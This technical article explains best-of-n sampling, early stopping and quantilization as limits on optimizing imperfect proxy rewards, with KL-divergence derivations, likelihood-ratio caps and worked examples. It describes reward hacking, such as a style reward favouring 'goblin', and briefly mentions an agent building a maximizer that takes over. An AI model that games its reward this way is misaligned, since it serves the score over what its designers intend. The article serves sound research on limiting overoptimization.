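# Best-of-n sampling, early stopping and quantilization as limits on optimizing a proxy score

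## Proxy scores, base distributions and limits on optimization

Best-of-n sampling, early stopping and quantilization are methods for limiting how far a machine-learning system optimizes a numerical score. Designers need such limits when the score only approximates what they want. A modest amount of optimization usually improves both the score and the results, but past some point, further gains in the score can make the results worse.

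The general pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, quote his 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In Hanoi in 1902, for example, a bounty produced a high count of rat tails without ridding the city of rats. The French colonial authorities feared plague and offered a few cents for every tail that residents brought to a police station. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview in Made in China Journal, the historian Michael Vann describes archival tallies that began at a few hundred dead rats a day, then commonly reached 7,000 to 14,000, and on one day exceeded 20,000. After three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off the tails and letting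 the animals go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rodents from all over northern Vietnam.

A milder case occurred with ChatGPT, which once offered a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, learned style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word "goblin".

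### The score and what it stands for

The tail count and the style reward are proxy scores, imperfect measures that somebody optimizes. The true reward is what the designers want, such as fewer rats or better answers. Researchers measure it with labels they trust or, in many experiments, define it by a stand-in, commonly a gold reward model, which is a large model whose scores they treat as the truth.

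*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. By that standard, nearly every usable measure is misspecified. In practice, it matters where the two rankings disagree and whether optimization pushes outputs into that region. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard experimental study of this effect.

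*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a toy example to show how a good proxy can lead to a bad choice. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy mixes real quality with a spurious feature, and one rare answer has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
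| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks reliable across answers drawn at random, where its correlation with the true reward is about 0.88. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will always return the trick. The trick has a true reward of 0.4, while random answers average 0.74.

### Policies, reward models and reinforcement learning

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, given an input. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The user receives one response drawn from that distribution.

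The base distribution is the distribution of outputs from the starting policy before any selection or further training. Many papers call this policy the reference policy. Every limit discussed here is defined relative to the base distribution, because people have usually seen enough of its outputs to know that most are acceptable, and because the labels used to build a proxy often describe outputs of this kind.

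A reward model is a network trained to predict human preferences, typically which of two responses a person would choose. It returns a number for each response. OpenAI says it uses reward models because judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human work, and predicting that judgment with a model takes far less effort.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a repeated loop. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update to the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The updated model writes the next round of responses, so the outputs that the proxy scores keep changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this shift as one reason why reward hacking, meaning high scores without the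 intended result, is a central concern in reinforcement learning.

### Two measures of distance from the base distribution

To limit optimization, one has to say how far a new policy has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an output drawn from the new policy, divide its new probability by its base probability and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the new policy's outputs, in units called nats:

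KL = Σ P_new(y) × ln( P_new(y) / P_base(y) )

If the base distribution is a fair coin and the new policy is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.529, and tails contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.161. The sum is 0.368 nats. A coin that always landed heads would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, from the fair one. Swapping the base and the new policy in the first example changes the sum from 0.368 to 0.511 nats.

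An optimization budget is a limit, set in advance, on how far the final policy may move from the reference policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a KL budget the consensus recipe against overoptimization. The recipe is to choose a number K, then find the policy with the highest average proxy score whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. In their model, K should grow only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy, so each tenfold increase in data justifies adding the same fixed amount to K.

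A likelihood-ratio cap instead limits how many times more probable any single output may become than it was under the base distribution. In the coin example, heads went from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, and tails went from 0.5 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.2. The largest ratio is 1.8, so a cap of 2 would allow the change but a cap of 1.5 would not.

The difference between an average and a maximum becomes serious for rare outputs. If the fair coin is tossed twenty times and the whole sequence is treated as one output, twenty heads has a probability of about one in a million. Suppose a new policy deliberately produces twenty heads once in a thousand tries and tosses fairly the rest of the time. Its KL divergence from fair tossing is about 0.006 nats, a tiny fraction of the divergence for the single biased toss, but it makes twenty heads roughly 1,050 times as likely. If that sequence stood for a disastrous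 action, a KL budget of 0.01 nats would allow the change. A cap of 2 on the probability ratio would hold the probability to about two in a million.

A cap of c on the probability ratio limits the KL divergence to at most ln c, because the divergence is an average of log ratios and none of them can exceed ln c. A KL budget, however, does not imply a useful cap. Gao and colleagues also caution that small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, while changes unrelated to the reward can use up KL without affecting either score.

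### Probe scores

A proxy score can come from a probe instead of a model that reads the finished text. A probe is a small classifier that estimates one concept, such as whether a statement is false, from a neural network's activations, which are the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the network processes text. Activations often carry information about such abstract concepts. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a tool for studying networks layer by layer.

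Training a probe starts with labelled examples, for instance transcripts that do or do not contain a lie. Researchers run the network on each one and record the activations at a chosen layer and token (a word or piece of a word). They then fit the classifier so that its output is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the rest. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the design that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call the most well-studied, the classifier is a logistic regression:

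probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. More elaborate probes combine many layers and tokens.

Most probes serve as monitors. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them as a reward for reducing hallucinations, a language model's false claims of fact. Grading such claims properly required a second large model with web search. The researchers trained probes to reproduce that model's verdicts, and could then grade each further attempt at a correction for about one-ninetieth of the cost. The probes also give every attempt a graded score, where a pass-or-fail check would often return only failures. Their main attraction is that they can reward behaviour that no simple program can verify, since simple programs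 can already check mathematics and code.

A score that takes little compute to calculate can still be inaccurate when it is optimized. A linear probe's output rises whenever the activations move in the direction w, whether or not the concept is present, and good performance on the labelled examples is weak evidence of accuracy on outputs that become common only after optimization. Prasad and colleagues argue that a very simple probe on features the network already has can express fewer wrong solutions than a large reward model trained on limited data. That is a reason to expect fewer errors, but it does not establish how far the score can be optimized before the remaining errors become a problem.

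### Three limits

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 raises the average true reward from 0.74 to 0.84, mostly because the good answer beats the fair one. At n = 100, the trick answer appears in most batches and wins whenever it appears, so the average true reward drops to 0.47. The average proxy score still rises, from 0.55 under the base distribution to 0.61 at n = 4 and 0.64 at n = 100.

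Quantilization ranks the base distribution by proxy score and samples at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to maximizing agents. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it crashes the market. A q-quantilizer caps the likelihood ratio, since it makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q at one half, the trick answer's share rises from 2% to 4%, nearly all the rest goes to the good answer, and the true reward is 0.88. With q at 2%, only the trick answer remains. The method depends on a sensible q and, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, on a trustworthy base distribution.

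Early stopping ends reinforcement learning before the proxy score has finished rising. In the same example, training that gradually shifts probability toward higher scores would first move it from the fair answer to the good one, because the gap between their scores is wide. Probability would move to the trick later, because the trick scores only 0.02 higher than the good answer. The aim is to stop between these two shifts. Developers can't tell from the proxy score when to stop, so they need a held-out true-reward curve, which shows the true reward at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), measured with labels that they never use for training. Many training set-ups also subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments this affected the true reward much as stopping earlier did.

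Best-of-n and quantilization select among the outputs of an unchanged base model, so switching off the selection restores the original behaviour. They require extra computation for each answer. Early stopping limits training, which changes the model itself. The trained model needs only one attempt per answer, but the procedure doesn't cap how much more likely a particular output can become, and the change can affect prompts that nobody rewarded. OpenAI applied its style reward only under the Nerdy personality but found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality.

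Selection does not change the network, so a probe that supplies the score is still applied to the network it was fitted to. Reinforcement learning can change the activations as well as the text if the probe is applied to the network being trained. Prasad and colleagues avoided this during training by computing rewards from a frozen copy of the original model.

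## Theory: how far best-of-n sampling moves from the base distribution

Showing a user only the winning outputs of best-of-n sampling is in effect sampling from a new policy. The distance between that policy and the base distribution has a simple formula that depends only on n. The same mathematics can be used to bound how much more likely any single output becomes, and to work out what happens when developers train a model on its own winning outputs and then select again.

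### Deriving the KL formula

For a single prompt, each possible output has a percentile u, the share of the base distribution whose proxy score is no higher than its own. An output at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the base policy produces. We assume for now that each output has negligible probability and that no two outputs have the same score. The percentiles of base outputs are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the proxy measures, and the highest-scoring output in a batch is always the one with the highest u.

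The winner's percentile falls below u only if all n draws fall below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·u^(n−1). Under the base policy the density is 1 everywhere, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, an output at the top becomes four times as likely and one at the median becomes half as likely.

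The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

The last integral is the average of ln u for a winner. Integration by parts gives −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
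| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

For large n, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base distribution is almost one nat less than ln n. OpenAI's 2022 article on measuring Goodhart's law notes that one might guess ln n, because best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. The divergence is lower because the best sample often falls below the top 1/n, as happens in about 37% of batches when n is large.

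Each fourfold increase in n adds at most 1.4 nats, so strong optimization by selection quickly comes to require a very large number of samples. The same article reports that reinforcement learning, on tasks such as summarization, could typically move about 10 nats from the base distribution before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per answer to move that far.

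Best-of-n sampling is also easy to study, because it requires no training and one set of labels works for many values of n. Researchers can label one pool of base outputs with the true reward. Then, for any n up to the size of the pool, they can take the output with the highest proxy score in each possible subset of size n and average the true rewards of those outputs.

### When outputs repeat

Many papers used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. A language model produces discrete outputs, and each one occupies an interval of percentiles as wide as its base probability. Let F be the probability that a base draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is y when all n draws score no higher than y but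 not all of them score lower:

P_new(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, so its probability is 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true value cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, which is the divergence of a policy that always returns the good output.

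*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that explains the inequality. The formula is the KL divergence between two distributions over percentiles. Converting percentiles into outputs merges all the percentiles that lead to the same output, and by the data-processing inequality, merging cannot increase the KL divergence. The proof also covers proxies that give several outputs the same score, and it shows that equality holds when scores are continuous and each score identifies a single output.

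The size of the formula's overestimate depends on how often a batch contains duplicates. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For δ of one in a million, this bound is a negligible 0.0005 nats at n = 16, but at n = 1,000 it is 2 nats, too large to guarantee much accuracy. Long answers usually have tiny individual probabilities, but short factual ones don't. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

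For such cases Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses ε, the base probability of the output that won:

d = (1−ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε)

Here (1−ε)ⁿ is the chance that a batch does not contain that output. When ε is tiny, the first term dominates and d approaches the usual formula. When the output is almost certain to appear, d approaches ln(1/ε), the distance to a policy that always returns it. In the two-output example at n = 4, d is 0.50, much closer than the usual formula to the true value of 0.46. The estimate never exceeds the usual formula. If ε is the probability of the best possible output, d is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. If ε is instead the probability of the observed winner, the researchers conjecture that the bound holds on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with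 this.

The estimate can still miss a rare output that hasn't been sampled. One of their test cases has five outputs. The highest-scoring one has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the other four split the rest equally. As n grows, the true KL divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats, then climbs toward 9.2 as n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. At n = 1,000, about nine batches in ten don't contain the rare output, and an estimate from one of those batches shows no sign of the later climb. The researchers note that the estimate can vary widely in cases like this.

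A true KL divergence below the formula's value therefore gives little reassurance about rare outputs. In the earlier three-answer example, where a trick answer with a 2% base probability had the highest proxy score, best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.47 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The difference comes from the two common answers, which often appear more than once in a batch. The trick answer's probability still rises from 2% to 7.8%, a factor of 3.9, which is close to the maximum factor of 4 for four draws.

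### No output becomes more than n times as likely

That maximum follows from the expression for P_new(y). The difference between two nth powers factors as

Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ = (F − F⁻) · [F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)]

The first factor, F − F⁻, is the base probability of y. The bracket contains n terms, each at most 1 because it is a product of probabilities, so P_new(y) is at most n times P_base(y). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training models to imitate best-of-n, similarly splits the expression into a penalty for low-ranked outputs and a correction for duplicates that lies between 1 and n.

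Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance that it appears at least once is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. The same bound applies to any set of outputs, such as those that contain a dangerous instruction. If the base policy produces such outputs once in a million answers, best-of-1,000 returns them at most once in a thousand, even if the proxy ranks them highest. If the base rate is already one in a thousand, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n of the base distribution has the same likelihood-ratio cap, and the next section covers its guarantees.

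Only outputs near the top of the ranking come close to the cap. At n = 16, in the continuous case, everything below about the 83rd percentile becomes less likely than before, and an output at the median falls to 1/2,048 of its base probability. Mroueh's bounds connect the cap with the KL formula through the Rényi divergence, a family of distances that weight large probability ratios more heavily as their order parameter rises. At order 1, the bound is ln n − (n−1)/n. As the order goes to infinity, the bound approaches ln n, the logarithm of the cap.

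### Repeated distillation compounds

Developers often distil best-of-n by training a model to produce in one sample what best-of-n would have chosen, which avoids drawing n samples for every answer. They can then apply best-of-n to the distilled model and distil again.

If the distillation is exact and the scorer stays the same, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n^k on the original policy, as Sessa and colleagues state. After one round, an output falls below percentile u of the original base distribution with probability uⁿ. In the next round, all n draws must fall below u for the selected output to do so, which has probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u raised to the power n². After k rounds the exponent is n^k.

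A small limit on each round can therefore allow a large total change. One to four rounds of best-of-4 correspond to the first four rows of the table above, and a fifth round amounts to best-of-1,024. Each round moves the model only 0.64 nats from the previous round's model, which adds up to 3.2 nats over five rounds, but the distance from the original base distribution is 5.9 nats. The cap on how many times more likely any single output can become rises from 4 to 1,024. Developers who want to limit the total change have to measure it from the original model or fix the number of rounds in advance.

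Changing the scorer between rounds breaks the exact equivalence, because the ranking changes. The cap of n^k still holds, since each round multiplies any probability by at most n whichever scorer is used. Some systems select the best of n continuations for each block of text instead of waiting for the full response. The factors multiply across blocks in the same way, so the cap for an answer of b blocks is n^b.

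Sessa and colleagues tested repeated distillation on news summarization with T5, a Google language model. When they distilled best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 with a fixed reference model, the proxy reward rose and then flattened, sooner for smaller n. When they used best-of-2 or best-of-4 but replaced the reference model with the current model every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising. The trade-off between score rank and KL divergence was essentially the same as with a fixed reference, as the theory predicts.

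They count it as an advantage that nobody has to choose the total amount of optimization beforehand. This is a drawback for anyone using n as a safety limit, because the procedure has no natural stopping point. Google fine-tuned its Gemma 1.1 models with a related method based on best-of-2. In that method, the reference model is a moving average that changes at every training step, so there is no count of rounds to convert into an equivalent n.

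Distillation is also inexact in practice. A network trained to imitate the winners may match them closely on average and still make some rare output far more likely than the cap allows, because the argument for the cap relies on choosing among n draws from the base model, and the distilled network answers in one attempt.

### Best-of-n and the best policy at the same distance

Many policies lie at any given KL divergence from the base distribution, and one of them has the highest average score. It has a standard form, called an exponential tilt:

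P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y) · e^(score(y)/λ)

A smaller constant λ means stronger optimization and moves the policy further from the base distribution. Best-of-n fits this form if we replace the score with the logarithm of its percentile u, because u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1)·ln u). Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n is therefore optimal for a different objective, the average log percentile, with λ = 1/(n−1). Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so stretching or squashing them without changing their order makes no difference.

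They conjecture that this makes best-of-n more resistant to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning. The three-answer example shows that ranking helps against errors with extreme scores but does worse when a bad output scores only slightly higher than a good one. The trick answer beats the good one by only 0.02, but ranking ignores the size of the margin, so best-of-4 raises the trick answer's probability to 7.8%. An exponential tilt with the same KL divergence raises it to 5.5%. If the proxy gave the trick answer a score of 5 instead of 0.64, best-of-4 would still return it 7.8% of the time, while the tilt would return it about 26% of the time.

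#### Measured by win rate

The win rate is the probability that an output from the new policy outscores a fresh output from the base policy, with ties counted as half. Comparing best-of-n with the base policy takes n+1 independent base draws, n for the selector to choose from and one as the opponent. If no scores tie, each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the selector wins with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound in general and that ties lower the win rate by at most (n−1)δ/2. In their two-output example, the win rate approaches 0.75 instead of 1 because half of the opponents are also good and tie with the selected output.

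*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence. This optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(c·u) for some constant c. At every n, best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of the optimal policy's at the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins about 67.6%.

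A simpler procedure draws outputs one at a time and returns the first to pass a score threshold. If a fraction w of base outputs pass, Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is ln(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. This win rate is lower than that of best-of-n at the same KL divergence. At 0.64 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-4, the threshold method wins 73.5% of comparisons, against 80% for best-of-4. However, it needs fewer draws on average to reach a given win rate. With an average of four draws per answer, it wins 87.5% of comparisons, at a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Which method looks better depends on whether computation or distance from the base distribution is more tightly limited.

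#### Measured by average score

Mroueh proves that if the base scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). This limit comes from the base distribution, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. When the scores are exactly normal, the exponential tilt reaches the limit and best-of-n comes close. The expected gain from best-of-n is 1.03σ at n = 4, where the limit is 1.13σ, and 3.24σ at n = 1,000, where the limit is 3.44σ.

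More general results cover the limit of long outputs. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, assume that a model picks each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. They show that if n grows exponentially with the length of the text, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal policy goes to zero. The independence assumption is unrealistic because language models choose each token based on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove the same convergence for models whose next token depends on a fixed window of previous tokens, provided that the score is a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring tokens.

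Both theorems concern a limit in which n becomes astronomically large, so the finite cases matter more in practice. Yang and colleagues checked these numerically with random distributions and scores. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten outputs it stayed below 0.5 nats. Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that, for a single output, the two policies coincide exactly when the score is a constant plus a multiple of ln u. For bounded scores, Mroueh bounds the gap between the policies by a constant divided by √n, but the constant grows quickly as λ shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest under strong optimization.

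*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that these closeness guarantees rely on bounded rewards, so they do not cover heavy-tailed scores. Even for well-behaved scores, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that no general guarantee exists at a fixed n. It proposes choosing among the n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. The resulting policy approaches the optimal tilt at a rate proportional to 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and finds that this comes very close to the optimal tilt in numerical tests.

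#### When the score is only a proxy

Almost all of these comparisons evaluate a policy by the same score used to select its outputs. A policy can be nearly optimal for the proxy at 3 nats and still have a lower true reward than the base distribution. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, with an imperfect reward model and a well-chosen n, best-of-n achieves the best possible guarantee for win rate, up to constant or logarithmic factors, but not for average reward. Best-of-n also remains vulnerable to reward hacking, and the paper proposes a variant that provably prevents it in the paper's setting.

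Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a more direct link between KL divergence and true reward. For a very small exponential tilt, the gain in true reward is approximately

gain ≈ ρ · σ_true · √(2·KL) + B · KL

Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across base outputs, and σ_true is the standard deviation of the true reward. The leading term has the same form as Mroueh's ceiling, scaled down by the correlation. The coefficient B depends on the true reward of the high-scoring outputs, and a negative B means the gain starts to flatten. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B. Choi and colleagues estimate both terms from repeated human ratings before any optimization, and tested their forecasts up to 0.10 nats. The standard formula gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2,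 the smallest n that involves any selection, so best-of-n falls outside the tested range unless duplicates or ties reduce its true KL divergence.

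## Quantilization: the guarantee, its assumptions and its tests

Best-of-n sampling limits how much more likely any output can become, but only as a side effect of drawing n samples. Jessica Taylor designed quantilization around this kind of limit. A q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy score of any policy that makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Taylor also proved that a q-quantilizer bounds the expected harm from anything the proxy leaves out.

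MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting a good-enough option instead of searching for the best one. An ordinary satisficer might meet its threshold by building a maximizer and letting it take over. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if that step has a very low probability under the base distribution.

### The guarantee and its proof

A q-quantilizer's top group contains the highest-scoring outputs whose base probabilities together add up to q. Within the group, outputs keep their relative probabilities:

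P_q(y) = P_base(y) / q if y is in the top group, and 0 otherwise

An output that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. In the earlier three-answer example, with q = 0.1, the trick answer has the highest score, so its probability rises from 2% to 20%. The good answer straddles the boundary and gets the other 80%. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only outputs the base policy could have produced.

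Taylor's guarantee concerns a hidden cost c(y), which is zero or positive for every output and which the proxy score ignores. It could measure, for example, how much worse an action is than doing nothing. Nobody needs to know what the function is. Because no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, no term in the average cost can rise by more than that factor:

Σ P_q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P_base(y) · c(y)

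A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base policy.

The q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy score of any policy that satisfies this inequality for every possible cost function. Such a policy must satisfy it for the function that assigns a cost of 1 to a single output y and 0 to everything else, where the inequality reduces to P_new(y) ≤ P_base(y)/q. Since y can be any output, the policy must obey this cap for every output. The q-quantilizer puts as much probability as the cap allows on the top-scoring output, then on the next, until the total reaches 1. Any other policy under the cap shifts some of that probability from higher-scoring outputs to lower-scoring or equal ones, so its average cannot be higher.

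Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 across base outputs, and one output in 10,000 does 1,000 points of damage that the proxy doesn't measure. The base policy's expected hidden damage is then 0.1 points. In the worst case, the damaging outputs are the highest-scoring ones.

| q | Average proxy score | Hidden cost in the worst case | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 5.00 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
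| 0.5 | 7.50 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.50 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 0.02 | 9.90 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 10.00 | 1,000 | −990 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer returns a damaging output at most once in 1,000 answers on average, and its guaranteed true reward is 8.5, compared with 4.9 for the base policy. At q = 0.02, the guaranteed reward falls back to 4.9, because the proxy score has little room left to rise while the worst-case expected loss grows in proportion to 1/q. If the damaging outputs were instead spread evenly across the scores, the expected loss would stay at 0.1 for every q.

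Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) derives the same policy from an assumption about the proxy. The designers know only that, on average across the base distribution, the proxy does not overestimate the true reward by much. They want the best worst-case result consistent with that knowledge, and they can also do nothing, which has a reward of zero. The solution is to quantilize with a suitable q if the guaranteed reward is positive and to do nothing otherwise.

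### Why the choice is random

A quantilizer can still return the highest-scoring output, which is the one a maximizer would choose. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer doesn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

Always taking one action is a large departure from the base distribution, even if the action ranks only at the 99th percentile. If its base probability was one in a million, it becomes a million times as likely, and its contribution to the expected hidden cost grows by the same factor. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this problem also affects algorithms that choose a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. When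 actions are continuous, each one has a base probability of zero, so the worst-case loss is unbounded.

Cutting off the top makes sense for designers who know that the errors are concentrated there. A reply to Altair notes that trimming is sometimes optimal if the proxy gets worse quickly enough as scores rise. Designers who know the whole distribution of the errors can calculate the best percentile and always choose the action there, although the answer is sometimes sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution. Taylor's guarantee requires no knowledge of where the errors are, and trimming does not help designers who lack that knowledge, because the damaging outputs could lie just below the cutoff. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles would then make those outputs about 11 times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with 10 times for sampling from the whole top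 10%.

### Sampling from a batch, and the comparison with best-of-n

Nobody can list every output of a language model, so a practical quantilizer works from samples. It draws N outputs from the base distribution, ranks them by proxy score and returns one at random from the top qN. With N = 100 and q = 0.1, it returns one of the ten highest-scoring outputs.

The cap still holds exactly. An output with base probability p appears N·p times per batch on average, and the quantilizer returns each copy with a probability of at most 1/(qN), so it returns that output with a probability of at most p/q.

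With N = 10 and q = 0.1, the top group has only one member, so the procedure is best-of-10. Larger batches bring the procedure closer to the exact quantilizer. The average percentile of the returned output rises from 90.9% at N = 10 to 94.6% at N = 100, and approaches 95% as N grows. The threshold method from the previous section gives the exact quantilizer if the threshold is the score that marks the top tenth, and it then needs ten draws on average.

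| Policy | Likelihood-ratio cap | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% |
| Best-of-26 | 26 | 2.30 | 96.3% |

These figures assume that no outputs repeat and no scores tie. At the same cap of 10, the quantilizer has a higher average percentile than best-of-10, as the optimality result requires. It also has a higher KL divergence from the base distribution, because it makes every output in the top tenth 10 times as likely and excludes the rest, while about 35% of best-of-10's answers come from below the 90th percentile. Best-of-26 has the same KL divergence as the 0.1-quantilizer and a higher average percentile, but it can make a single output 26 times as likely.

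How the two methods compare on risk depends on where the hidden costs are. If costly outputs are spread evenly through the top tenth of the ranking, the 0.1-quantilizer makes them 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, and best-of-10 makes them 6.5 times as likely. If they are confined to the top thousandth, both methods make them about 10 times as likely. A designer who mainly worries about a rare disaster at the very top of the ranking therefore faces almost the same risk with either method, and gets a better average proxy score from the quantilizer.

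### When the base distribution is already costly

The guarantee caps cost at a multiple of the base policy's cost, so it is only as good as the base distribution. If a robot's base distribution is random motor commands, almost all of them leave it twitching on the floor. Only an extremely small q would ever get it to make coffee, and the cap would then be too high to be useful. If people steer the robot by joystick and succeed about half the time, their actions are a much better base distribution. A quantilizer with q at one quarter could then choose only successful attempts, and its hidden cost would be at most four times that of human control.

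*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilization over a uniform base distribution, among other decision rules. A uniform distribution gives every option the same probability, so it contains no human judgment about which options are dangerous. The likelihood-ratio cap still holds, but it multiplies the expected harm under the base distribution, which could be large.

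A base distribution can also be too narrow. A very accurate model of one person in one situation might give a single action 99% probability. The alternatives then share the remaining 1%, which a 0.1-quantilizer can raise to at most 10%. It would therefore choose the predicted action at least 90% of the time, however good the alternatives were.

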